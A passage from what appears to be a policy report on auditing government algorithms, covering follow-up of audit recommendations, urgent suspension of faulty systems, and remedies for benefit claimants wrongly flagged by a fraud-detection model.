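Each recommendation should have a responsible official, a deadline and a test of success. The deadline should depend on the harm. An agency may reasonably take three months to complete missing documentation, but not to restore payments it has wrongly stopped. Agencies should publish progress reports, but the auditor should decide when a recommendation is complete. If agencies report 20 recommendations as complete and 5 of them are not, checking 5 of the 20 at random gives the auditor about an 81% chance of finding at least one that is incomplete. For a finding about the model's behaviour, the auditor should repeat the original test on new cases.

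Some faults, such as OXREC's swapped formulas, are too serious to leave in place until the next progress report. Data protection authorities in the EU can order an organisation to stop processing personal data, but a supreme audit institution usually has no such power.

Auditors should send urgent findings to a regulator or court that can order a suspension within days. Letting auditors suspend systems themselves would prevent some harm, but it would also involve them in running the agency, and they might later have to audit the effects of their own order. Until the regulator or court decides, the agency should have to stop using the system or publish its reasons for continuing. Suspension can also cause harm if staff cannot handle the extra work, and an agency can often remove a system's worst effects without switching it off. A benefits agency, for example, could keep its model but stop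 delaying payments to the people the model flags.

### Remedies for people already affected

Correcting a model does not help the people it has already wrongly flagged, so the agency should find them by rerunning past cases from its logs through the corrected version. It should then tell them what happened and reopen their cases without waiting for them to apply, because many never knew a model had scored them. After Robodebt, some Australians waited years for their refunds.

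The remedy is less obvious when the fault is a difference between groups. Suppose 20,000 honest claimants of nationality B applied while version 4.2 was in use. At a false positive rate of 3%, the model flagged 600 of them. At nationality A's rate of 1%, it would have flagged 200. The excess is 400 people, but nobody can tell which of the 600 they are. The agency should therefore review all 600 cases, pay any money it still owes with interest, and compensate people for losses caused by the delay, such as late-rent charges.

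The agency also has to correct its records. A past investigation may count against a claimant the next time they apply, or another agency may have received the flag. If investigators wrongly recorded some claimants as fraudulent and the supplier trains the next model on those files, the new model could learn the same mistake.
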